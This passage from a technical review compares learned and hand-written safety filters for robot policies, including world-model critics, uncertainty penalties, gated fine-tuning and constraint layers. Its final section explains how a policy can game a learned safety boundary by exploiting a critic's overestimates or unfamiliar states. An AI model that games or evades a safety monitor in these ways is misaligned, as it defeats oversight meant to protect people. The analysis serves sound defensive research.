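| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's risk limit prevented only three more accidents and left 35 runs unfinished. The latent safety filter reduced accidents from 18 to 10 and every run finished, though one in five still ended with a fallen block. Some of the drop in accidents could be luck in a test of this size.

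For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor task policy on demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often lost most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

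The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, although the recordings showed only red bags on a wooden table. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder can match bags that look alike, but the world model has only learned how one kind of bag moves. They tested each bag by replaying a single unsafe movement, so the results don't give a failure rate.

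### The car that jumped to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a more serious weakness. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training recording shows it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into the rectangle, it shows the car inside and then suddenly in a safe position elsewhere, because the model tends to return to the kinds of scene it trained on.

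The recursion makes this error more dangerous because it scores each state by the best action available. Suppose a car is already too close to the rectangle to turn away, so the state's true value is negative. If the world model predicts that driving straight will put the car on clear ground, the critic can give the state a positive value. The fallback policy, which is meant to keep the car safe, then learns to exploit the model's error by driving into the rectangle, since that action has the highest score.

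### Treating uncertainty as failure

The remedy from Seo and colleagues, UNISafe, counts a step as a failure if the world model's prediction is too uncertain. To measure this, they train an ensemble of five or ten small networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and differ where there are none. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and the uncertainty score u is:

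u = H(all predictions combined) − average H of the separate predictions

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If a block really could fall either way, every network should predict the same wide range, and the two terms cancel. The score rises only when the networks disagree, which suggests missing data.

The score has to consider the state and the action together, because the scene after an imagined jump looks ordinary. In a car test without any recorded failures, the filter recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states when it checked only for unusual latent states, and 95 per cent with the disagreement score.

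The new safety margin is the smaller of the classifier's score and κ(ε − u), where ε is the highest value allowed for the uncertainty u and κ is a scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The recursion passes this margin back to earlier states, so the filter can turn the robot around before it reaches unfamiliar states. An extended version stops the robot if even the fallback action is too uncertain.

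Seo and colleagues chose ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a limit from held-out examples. For a simulated task with stacked blocks, they held out 100 recordings. They found the uncertainty value that 95 per cent of steps stayed below in each recording, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these values. A new run under the same conditions has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least 95 per cent of its steps within that limit.

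This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't ensure that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because nobody has a labelled sample of everything that the recordings lack. The filter's performance also depends heavily on the choice of ε. In the car test, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95 to 43 per cent.

### Gains and costs of the extra caution

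In the stacked-block task, the robot has to pull out the middle block of three without letting the top one fall off. Seo and colleagues tested the filters with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and with one trained to imitate safe demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
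| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation policy, the original filter increased failures, which could happen if its fallback policy sometimes steered towards escapes that the world model wrongly predicted. UNISafe reduced failures by 29 percentage points, but unfinished runs rose by 24 points. It also intervened more often than the original filter, replacing 38 per cent of the reinforcement learning policy's actions, compared with 7 per cent.

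The clearest gain came on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The 720 training recordings included 90 collapses. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 movements that had toppled the tower, and it fell again in 82 per cent of replays with the original filter but in 8 per cent with UNISafe. Since every replayed movement was dangerous, this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe one.

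Uncertainty is also an imperfect warning, because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as in any recording. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle even with UNISafe in use.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery area, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered the robot away in time. Their guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. Because the filter can respond to an error only after observing it, Cao and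 Bansal start each run with the widest radius. A sudden change later in the run could still cause harm before the radius grows.

### Changing the boundary with a picture

The classifier in these filters detects one kind of failure, so a new rule normally requires a new critic. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of what the robot should avoid. For a robot sweeping sweets across a table, the image might show the sweets in a forbidden corner.

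AnySafe encodes the image and measures its similarity to the current latent state. The world model's latent states are poorly suited to this comparison, so an extra network, the projector, learns to make similarity reflect the positions of objects. During training, Agrawal and colleagues pick random recorded images as the thing to avoid, and the critic learns to predict how closely the robot will come to matching any of them. The user can then change the image without retraining the filter.

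The user also has to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that do and use conformal prediction to set a threshold that should catch a chosen share of such pairs, 90 per cent in the sweeping task. In a car simulation, they set this threshold for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, so the same critic could enforce boundaries of different sizes. However, 8 to 12 per cent of runs still entered the circle. The statistical guarantee covers the similarity measure but not errors in the critic.

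This flexibility made AnySafe somewhat less accurate. In the car simulation, it classified 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed region. AnySafe's figure rose to 48 per cent without the projector. On a real arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps towards regions specified by images, and AnySafe kept the objects outside those regions in more than 98 per cent of states. When two fixed filters had each learned a different region, AnySafe could also protect a region between them that neither filter recognised.

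AnySafe assumes that the image resembles something in the world model's recordings. Its projector also needs detailed labels, which in the sweeping task were the positions of the objects. With labels like these, the robot would learn from a picture of a broken glass where the glass is, but not to avoid breaking glasses.

### Changing the boundary with a sentence

A sentence such as "avoid the milk box" can express a rule more directly. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single critic that takes the rule, the camera images and the robot's joint positions as input. The VLM inside π0.5, an existing VLA, converts these inputs into one latent state. They trained the critic in an ordinary simulator instead of a world model.

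In one task, the robot had to move a block past household objects. The filter reduced collisions with the forbidden objects from 76 to 46 per cent of runs, but successful deliveries fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, while the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62 to 6 per cent. The filter did better at making the robot pick up three coloured blocks in a specified order. The unfiltered robot never followed the order, while the filtered one did in 80 per cent of runs.

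Tabbara and colleagues then tested whether the filter blocked contact with only the object named in the sentence or with every object. They steered the robot towards the named object in one run and towards an unnamed object in another. A useful filter should prevent contact with the named object and allow it with the other.

| Task | Objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
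|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table | New | 56% | 70% |

When moving a block among new objects, the robot touched the object named in the rule almost as often as the unnamed one, so little of the rule had transferred. It did better with new colours, following the order in 82 per cent of runs with three blocks, but with four blocks the new colours lowered the figure from 64 to 44 per cent. All the new rules also closely resembled the old ones, with a different object or colour in the same kind of sentence.

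The failure signal in these tests was still a distance supplied by the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using a VLM to judge failures, but the most accurate of the eleven they tested recognised only 56 per cent of the failures in a set of images. Two of the others classified every image as safe. A sentence can select a boundary that the critic has learned, but someone still has to provide reliable examples of violations.

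### What the recordings must contain

Seo and colleagues measured how much examples of failure affect the filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. They started with 1,000 expert drives that never entered an unsafe state and added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle.

| Random drives added | Failures among recorded states | Accuracy, original filter | Accuracy, UNISafe |
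|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe helped most when failures were rare and made no difference once the recordings covered them well. The setting also favoured it, because the expert drives came from a program that had access to the exact boundary and acted at random everywhere else, so unfamiliar states were mostly unsafe. This wasn't true outside the edges of the map, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. Many unfamiliar things in a kitchen are also harmless, but a robot there has no equivalent information for switching off the penalty.

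The critic also has to learn how to escape failures, so recordings of failures alone aren't enough. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's recordings, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error only makes the filter too restrictive, whereas missing data on the failure itself can lead the world model to predict an escape that doesn't exist. The recordings therefore need to include near misses and recoveries as well as accidents, with a range of actions in each. They also need to cover the materials and surfaces the robot will encounter, since filters that worked elsewhere failed with new packaging and on a slippery floor. The held-out recordings used to set a threshold should come from the same conditions.

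Even when the recordings are good, the encoder can lose information by compressing them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and counts the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. If nine safe pushes and one unsafe push fall into the same cell, a filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the unsafe push only by refusing all ten. Conformal prediction can limit how many unsafe actions such a filter accepts, but it can't limit these needless refusals.

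Mootz and colleagues compared three uses of the safety labels in a navigation task: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate encoder. With the same limit on accepted hazards, the separate encoder led to the fewest needless refusals and the most completed journeys. It can recover details that the world model's encoder discards, but only if the sensors recorded them. An ordinary camera doesn't record heat, for example, so it may not show that wax is too hot until the wax has started to melt. For a task with wax, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) therefore compares a filter trained on colour images with one that also receives infrared.

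## Using the boundary while fine-tuning the task policy

A developer has to decide what happens when the task policy favours an action that the safety critic rates as risky. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray down a corridor. The policy chooses a fast step with probability 0.5, a normal step with probability 0.3 and a slow step with probability 0.2. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a fall at 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, respectively. The training program can block the fast step, penalise it, suspend the task reward until the robot is safe again, or replace the step with a safer one. The choice affects how often the robot fails during training and whether anything checks its actions after training.

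### Blocking risky actions

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, blocks risky actions with a mask. During fine-tuning, the robot takes action a in state s with probability:

π(a | s) / Z if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the task policy, Q is the critic's risk score, ε is the threshold, and Z is the total probability of the actions the mask allows. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot can't take the fast step, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The mask applies from the start of the new task, so the robot doesn't have to fall to learn that a step is dangerous, provided the critic already rates it as risky.

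Real robots choose from a continuous range of actions. SQRL therefore draws several candidates from the policy, discards the risky ones and picks from the rest. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest risk score. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the run.

Masking risky actions doesn't change which actions the policy proposes. To train the policy to propose less risky ones, SQRL also adds the term ν(ε − Q(s, a)) to the training objective, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. Another method in the comparison used the critic's risk estimate only as a penalty, without a mask. It also learned the navigation task well, but only SQRL kept falls rare during learning, at about 1 per cent.

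The four-legged robot also learned faster and more steadily with SQRL, because the unconstrained robot kept trying new movements that made it fall, and each fall ended the run early. SQRL cut the fall rate to about 5 per cent, a third of the unconstrained rate, but that is still high for real hardware. Fine-tuning took 500,000 steps and each run lasted at most 500, so if the figure counts falls per run, the robot fell at least 50 times.

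On the cube task, masking made the robot hand safer but less successful. The hand had practised turning the cube 90 degrees and then had to turn it 135 degrees. It probably did worse partly because the published algorithm doesn't update the critic during fine-tuning. If the critic wrongly rates a useful movement as dangerous, the robot never tries it, so no new data can correct the mistake.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the critic is perfect and that an escape is available from every state short of failure. It also assumes that the pre-training data cover everything the robot meets during fine-tuning, and that any action that can cause failure on the next step does so with a probability above ε. The experiments did not impose any of these four conditions.

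The condition on immediate failures does not cover small risks that add up. If a robot has a 4 per cent chance of falling at every step, its score at γ = 0.7 is about 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 never blocks it, even though it has an 87 per cent chance of falling within 50 steps.

Full coverage is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a new task usually takes the robot into new states. When a robot runs faster, it lands and leans differently, so the critic has to extrapolate. The critic's scores also reflect the physics of the practice environment. SQRL still worked when Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25 per cent, but the proof doesn't cover that change.

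### Charging for cost

A penalty doesn't require a safety critic trained in advance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used one to fine-tune a VLA for household tasks. The policy trains on r − λc, reward minus weighted cost. In the usual form of this method, the program adjusts the weight after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost per run − d))

Here d is the cost budget and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the fast step earns 2 more reward than the normal one but adds 1 to the expected cost. The fast step is worth taking at λ = 1 but not at λ = 3. Once the policy slows down, its average cost may drop below the budget. The weight λ then falls, and once it is below 2, the fast step is worth taking again. Tayal and Nambi list this oscillation among the weaknesses of the penalty method, along with its sensitivity to settings such as η.

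Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a VLA trained on millions of frames of expert behaviour, and fine-tuned it in a simulator with a huge variety of generated houses. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from elsewhere. It earned a reward only for completing the task, while the simulator charged two kinds of cost:

- The object cost is 1 if a step moves or turns one object beyond a set limit, 2 if it disturbs two or more, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to protect things unrelated to the task.
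- The robot cost covers harm to the robot itself, such as repeated collisions with walls and other fixed structures.

Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, covers tight corners, fragile collections, precariously placed objects, dangerous equipment and objects that have dropped out of the robot's view.

SafeVLA improved safety by 83.58 per cent on average and task performance by 3.85 per cent compared with FLaRe, which fine-tunes on task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that the upper bound on unsafe behaviour fell to a thirty-fifth of its former level. This is encouraging because a limit on average cost doesn't by itself prevent rare disasters. The gains persisted under changes such as new lighting, materials and colours.

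The penalty seems to work less well when the robot also has to handle objects. In tests by Tayal and Nambi, SafeVLA's cost was 86 per cent lower than that of an unconstrained policy on Safety-CHORES Nav, but only 36 per cent lower on Safety-CHORES Fetch. The object cost is also crude, because knocking over a wine glass counts as much as nudging a cushion, and knocking over ten glasses in one step counts no more than knocking over two. A better cost function could fix this, but a penalty would still allow any violation whose reward outweighs it.

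### Suspending the reward

ShieldVLA uses its critic as a gate, which decides for each training step whether the policy learns from the task reward or from the critic. High scores mean safety here, unlike in SQRL. The training loss for an observation o is:

task loss if Q(o, ā) > δ, and −β · Q(o, ā) otherwise

Here ā is the policy's average action and δ is the safety threshold. When the critic's score is above δ, the policy trains as it would without any constraint. When the score is at or below δ, the program ignores the task reward, computes which small change to the action would raise the score, and adjusts the policy's weights to move the action that way. This teaches the policy to recover from danger without a separate recovery policy, but also leads it towards any action that the critic overrates.

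Like λ, the multiplier β adjusts to the average cost. It stays between 0.5 and 15 and affects only the steps that the critic rates as unsafe. But both kinds of update change the same network, so learning to recover beside an obstacle can alter how the robot behaves in open space.

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments: the Dubins-VL car, a TurtleBot that drives to a coloured ball, a Franka arm that reaches past an upright cylinder, and two Safety-CHORES tasks that use a wheeled robot with an arm. The comparison also includes VisionCBF, an earlier method that adds a safety filter to a fixed policy. Each table cell gives the share of runs that succeeded without a violation, then the average cost per run.

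| Task | No constraint | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | 0.32 / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / 1.22 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.80 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

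ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on both cost and success in every environment. The average cost reduction of 57 per cent that Tayal and Nambi claim is too high, since the costs in the table give 47 per cent. The discrepancy comes from Dubins-VL, where the table gives ShieldVLA's cost as 1.30 but the accompanying text gives it as zero. The average is 57 per cent only if zero is used. The claimed average gain in success, 0.13, matches the table.

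ShieldVLA's main advantage over VisionCBF is that it completes more tasks. Its success rate was 0.24 higher on average, but its cost was only about 17 per cent lower, and on Safety-CHORES Nav its cost was higher. ShieldVLA also exceeded its own cost budget on two tasks, reaching 3.50 on Franka-Reach (budget 2.0) and 6.90 on TurtleBot-Nav (budget 3.0). The TurtleBot-Nav comparison is a little unfair, because the test runs could last four times as long as the training runs.

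### What the gate contributes

Tayal and Nambi trained another TurtleBot policy that used the same critic as a penalty, to separate the gate's effect from the critic's. The table also includes SafeVLA for comparison.

| Method on TurtleBot-Nav | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| New critic, used as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| New critic, used as a gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

The new critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate for nearly all of the gain in success, although Tayal and Nambi credit the gate with both improvements. With the critic as a penalty, the cost was about half of SafeVLA's, while success barely differed. The gate then raised success by 0.21 and lowered the cost by only another 0.90. These results are from one task, though, and Tayal and Nambi report no spread across training seeds for the penalty version.

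The test also doesn't quite measure what they call the key insight, that the gate applies no penalty in safe states. The penalty in the comparison was λ · max(0, −Q), which is zero wherever the critic's score is positive, so it didn't penalize most safe states either. The main difference was in the unsafe states, where the penalty version still trained on the task reward and the gated version didn't. Dropping the reward there may explain the benefit, perhaps because the policy no longer learns to push past an obstacle towards its goal.

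In the TurtleBot simulation, the robot can drive through the obstacle, and the cost is the number of steps it spends inside. A policy can therefore practise recovering after it has failed. Tayal and Nambi tested only in simulators, and a recovery update may help less on hardware because a real robot can't drive through a wall.

ShieldVLA's critic and gate affect only training, which casts doubt on the researchers' explanation for its reported advantage over SafeVLA under new colours and lighting. They suggest that the critic became more cautious and the gate acted earlier. On the TurtleBot, both methods' costs also rose by about 55 per cent when colour and lighting changed together, so ShieldVLA kept its lead but was not proportionally more robust. It did better on Safety-CHORES Nav, where its cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77 while SafeVLA's rose from 1.82 to 3.27.

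### Fading the reward out gradually

A gate switches abruptly, so a score just above the threshold and one just below it lead to completely different updates. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, a method that first trains a policy on recordings and then fine-tunes it on the robot, blend the two. During fine-tuning, they weight each action by:

(1 − u) · β₁ · Aᵣ − u · β₂ · A_c

Here u is the estimated probability that the robot will violate a constraint from its current state. Aᵣ and A_c measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average action, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed scaling factors. Suppose both factors are 1 and the fast step brings 2 extra reward and 3 extra cost. The step's weight is 1.5 where u is 0.1, so training makes the step more likely there, but the weight falls to −1.0 where u is 0.6, so training makes it less likely.

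Cao and colleagues also keep a frozen copy of the original policy alongside the new one. Each policy proposes an action, and the program usually picks the action with the better balance of expected reward and cost. This lets the original policy take over while the new one is still poor. In an ablation on one simulated task, fine-tuning a single policy directly was less stable at the start.

On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, FOSP earned more reward after fine-tuning than SafeDreamer, another safe method based on a world model. Its average cost was also lower (0.54 versus 1.01), but only because of one task. On the other four, the average was 0.15 for FOSP and 0.13 for SafeDreamer.

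The real-robot test is more informative because it shows what happened during and after fine-tuning. A Franka arm had to reach targets past obstacles that were absent from its recordings. Each pair of figures gives the share of 20 runs that succeeded and the share that violated the constraint.

| Stage | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% / 50% | 30% / 50% | 20% / 60% |
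| During fine-tuning | 45% / 40% | 35% / 45% | 40% / 40% |
| After fine-tuning | 65% / 20% | 60% / 30% | 50% / 20% |

The arm improved after only 40 training updates. Cao and colleagues describe the fine-tuning itself as safe, but the arm still hit obstacles in 8 or 9 of every 20 runs while it learned. That collision rate may be acceptable for a slow arm and soft obstacles. For anything fragile, a weighted update also needs a mask or filter to block the worst actions.

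The mix of recordings also mattered in simulation. The policy became aggressive and often violated the constraints when there were too few unsafe examples, and became so cautious that it hardly explored when there were too many.

### Training with the filter switched on

A developer can also keep the critic on the robot as a safety filter. The simplest way is to train the task policy first and add the filter later, but then the policy has not been trained to handle the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., September 2026) instead trains the policy with the filter in place.

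Wu and colleagues used a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to cross the other's line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a critic and a fallback policy against a simulated opponent whose only aim was to make the robot fail. Then they trained the task policy, with the filter checking every action. If the critic rejects an action, the filter searches for the closest acceptable one, so the fast step in the corridor might become a slightly slower one. If the search fails, the fallback policy takes over.

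In theory, filtering the policy's actions needn't reduce performance. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the policy can still use the best safe strategy. Wu and colleagues extend this argument to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. A learned filter isn't perfect, and if it blocks safe actions, it may block the best safe strategy.

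The next table compares this approach with one that ends a training run whenever the robot breaks a rule and one that uses a Lagrange multiplier. In the second game, the robots play attacker and defender. Each cell shows the share of games won, then the share without a safety violation.

| Training method | Filter during play | Equal roles | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |
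| Ends run on violation | No | 56.0% / 84.2% | 68.1% / 69.7% |
| Ends run on violation | Added afterwards | 51.3% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | No | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| Lagrange multiplier | Added afterwards | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that, in the game with equal roles, adding a filter after training improves safety but barely raises the win rate. Their results for the attack and defence game are stronger evidence for training with the filter. In that game, adding it after training lowered the first comparison method's win rate by 22 percentage points and didn't make the method safer. Wu and colleagues suggest that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

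The policy trained with the filter still broke a safety rule in about one game in ten. It never had to learn what happens when nothing corrects an unsafe proposal, so the filter probably has to stay on. The published comparisons don't include the same policy without the filter.

Against a human opponent, the real robot scored in 7 of 10 attacks and succeeded in 7 of 10 defences, compared with 5 and 6 for the next-best method. Ten trials per role are too few to establish a difference that small. The system also relied on trackers attached to the robot and the person. Its policy is a small network that takes 62 measurements of position and movement as input, so these results don't show how well the approach would work for a VLA with a camera.

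### Writing the limits by hand

Some limits don't need learning at all. An engineer knows how far each joint of an arm can turn and how high the table is. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, placed a layer called ATACOM between a VLA and the robot to enforce such limits. The layer computes:

safe action = drift correction + error correction + B(s) · proposed action

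The matrix B(s) reshapes the proposed action so that the robot moves along a limit instead of through it. If the VLA proposes moving the gripper down and to the left when the gripper is almost touching the table, the layer removes most of the downward movement and keeps the leftward movement. The drift correction compensates for changes that would happen without any action, and the error correction brings the robot back if a disturbance has carried it past a limit. The layer can run 60 times a second, although the VLA proposes actions only 15 times a second.

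ATACOM needs a model of how the robot moves and a smooth formula for each limit, but its mathematical guarantee of safety doesn't depend on a learned critic. To handle obstacles, Tölle and colleagues surrounded each object with a box, covered the arm with imaginary spheres, and required that the spheres never overlap the boxes.

They tested the layer on a real Franka arm controlled by π0, which they had fine-tuned on about 300 demonstrations of picking things up but hadn't trained for use with the layer. The unprotected arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, while the layer kept the arm's movements safe. The layer raised the success rate for small fruit because the gripper no longer lost its alignment by hitting the table. Success fell slightly on the two harder tasks. When the target was a ball beside a large box, successful runs took 30 seconds on average with the layer, up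 from 23 without it.

In a simulated air hockey test, fine-tuning on safe demonstrations wasn't enough to make a policy safe. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned Octo, another robot policy, on 500 safe examples of an expert hitting the puck, and tested it at several points during training. Octo got better at scoring but kept breaking the safety limits, such as the permitted height of the mallet above the table. With the layer, it stayed within the limits at every checkpoint and scored about as often. Fine-tuning the policy doesn't change the layer, because the layer isn't part of the policy.

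The guarantee covers only what someone has specified and measured correctly. In the Franka tests, the layer needed several depth cameras, and Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around obstacles by hand so that the boxes would be reliable. The spheres cover only the arm, so a long object in the gripper would need extra spheres.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same robot, so a developer has to choose between them partly by how they work. Hand-written limits are the natural place to start because they need no safety training, act from the first step, and can stay in place whatever else changes. A learned boundary then only has to handle the remaining harms, such as spills.

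If the robot has to learn where failures matter, there is a stronger case for masking than for a penalty or a gate. Masking restricts actions during learning, while the other two reduce violations only as the policy improves. Masking depends on a practice environment that resembles the real one, and on a critic that isn't too cautious for the new task. A developer can check both with a few slow or supervised runs before fine-tuning begins.

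A penalty suits training in a simulator, where accidents do no real harm and the program can measure safety violations directly. It's simple, and SafeVLA shows that it can work in varied household scenes. Some violations remain, however, so a penalty is a poor choice as the only protection against serious harm.

Gating is worth trying if a penalty makes the robot too cautious to finish its task, or if the robot can't run a critic while it operates. The evidence for choosing gating over a penalty comes mainly from one simulated task, and training can take a lot of compute. ShieldVLA took 64 GPU-hours on TurtleBot-Nav and about 700 on Safety-CHORES Fetch.

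A filter is the better choice if the robot can run one and has the sensors the filter needs, because it still checks the policy's actions after training. The touchdown results suggest using the filter during fine-tuning too. If the developer can't retrain the policy, adding a filter afterwards may still prevent some accidents, but the policy and filter need to be tested together for both safety and task success.

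## How a policy games a learned boundary

Whichever method a developer chooses, training pushes the policy towards actions that score well on the learned boundary, including any that the boundary wrongly rates as safe. The policy can therefore game the boundary without intending to, in four ways. It can choose actions whose safety the critic overestimates, drift into states absent from the critic's training data, reduce its penalties by doing very little, or change the inputs to the danger signal without changing the outcome.

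### The best-looking of 50 actions

Picking the action with the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose a critic scores 50 equally safe actions, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. On average, the critic overrates the highest-scoring action by about 2.25σ. This overestimate grows with the number of actions, from 1.54σ for 10 to 3.24σ for 1,000.

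Now suppose that all 50 actions are unsafe, each with a true score of −0.1, and that σ is 0.1. A filter accepts any score above 0.1, so an action passes only if its error exceeds 2σ. A single action has a 2.3 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 68 per cent. A developer who tests the critic on random actions will measure the 2.3 per cent rate, and so underestimate how often a policy that searches for a high score will find an unsafe action that passes.

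The critic overrates the winning action less when the actions truly differ in safety. If their true safety varies as much as the critic's errors do, only half of the winning action's lead comes from error, and the critic overrates that action by about 1.6σ.

When ShieldVLA recovers from danger, it changes the action in the direction that raises the critic's score, rather than comparing a list of actions. That direction depends on the slopes of both the true safety and the critic's error. Where nearby actions are equally safe, the true slope is zero, so the update follows only the error. Repeated updates can then move the action to a peak in the critic's score that doesn't exist in the true safety. The 2.25σ figure doesn't apply exactly because neighbouring actions tend to have similar errors, but the bias is in the same direction.

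ShieldVLA's gate can keep the policy in a region that the critic wrongly rates as safe. The policy trains on the task reward alone there, so it keeps collecting reward and nothing in the loss pushes it out. Collisions in the region raise the multiplier β, but β has no effect in states that the critic rates as safe, so the increase can't correct the policy there.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of how an ordinary penalty can fail in the same way. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0. The training data didn't include the harm, so the learned cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The unsafe action's penalised score is 1 − λ × 0 = 1, however large λ becomes. The real cost stays over budget, so λ rises without limit while the policy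 stays the same. If λ keeps climbing while violations stay constant, the cost model may therefore be missing a harm.

### Measured errors in cost critics

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 directly test whether policies exploit a learned safety critic. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran one of the closest, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Their critics predict future cost, so underestimates are the dangerous errors. They tested CPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier more smoothly than the usual rule. They compared the critics' estimates with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. With both methods, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training on several simulated tasks.

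Gao and colleagues attribute the critic's underestimates to selection. When the policy exceeds its budget, training favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which are often the ones whose cost the critic underestimates. The recursion then passes the error back to earlier states. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a critic that learns too slowly to keep up with the policy could also underestimate a rising cost. The measurements also compare average estimates, so they don't show a policy moving towards a particular error.

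One remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states from recent training and adds an extra cost when the robot reaches a similar state. In four navigation tasks and four simulated running tasks, it reduced violations and earned about as much reward as other methods. Replacing the extra cost with a constant made the policy perform worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which action has the lowest estimated cost. MICE adds cost only near the unsafe states in its memory, but that memory can contain only harms that have already happened.

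### States the critic never saw

A critic can make much larger errors where it has no data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gives the example of a robot handling a bag. If the critic learns mainly from a fallback policy that avoids the bag, its training data may not include any grasps. But when the critic is used as a filter, it has to evaluate whether the task policy can safely drag the bag across the table.

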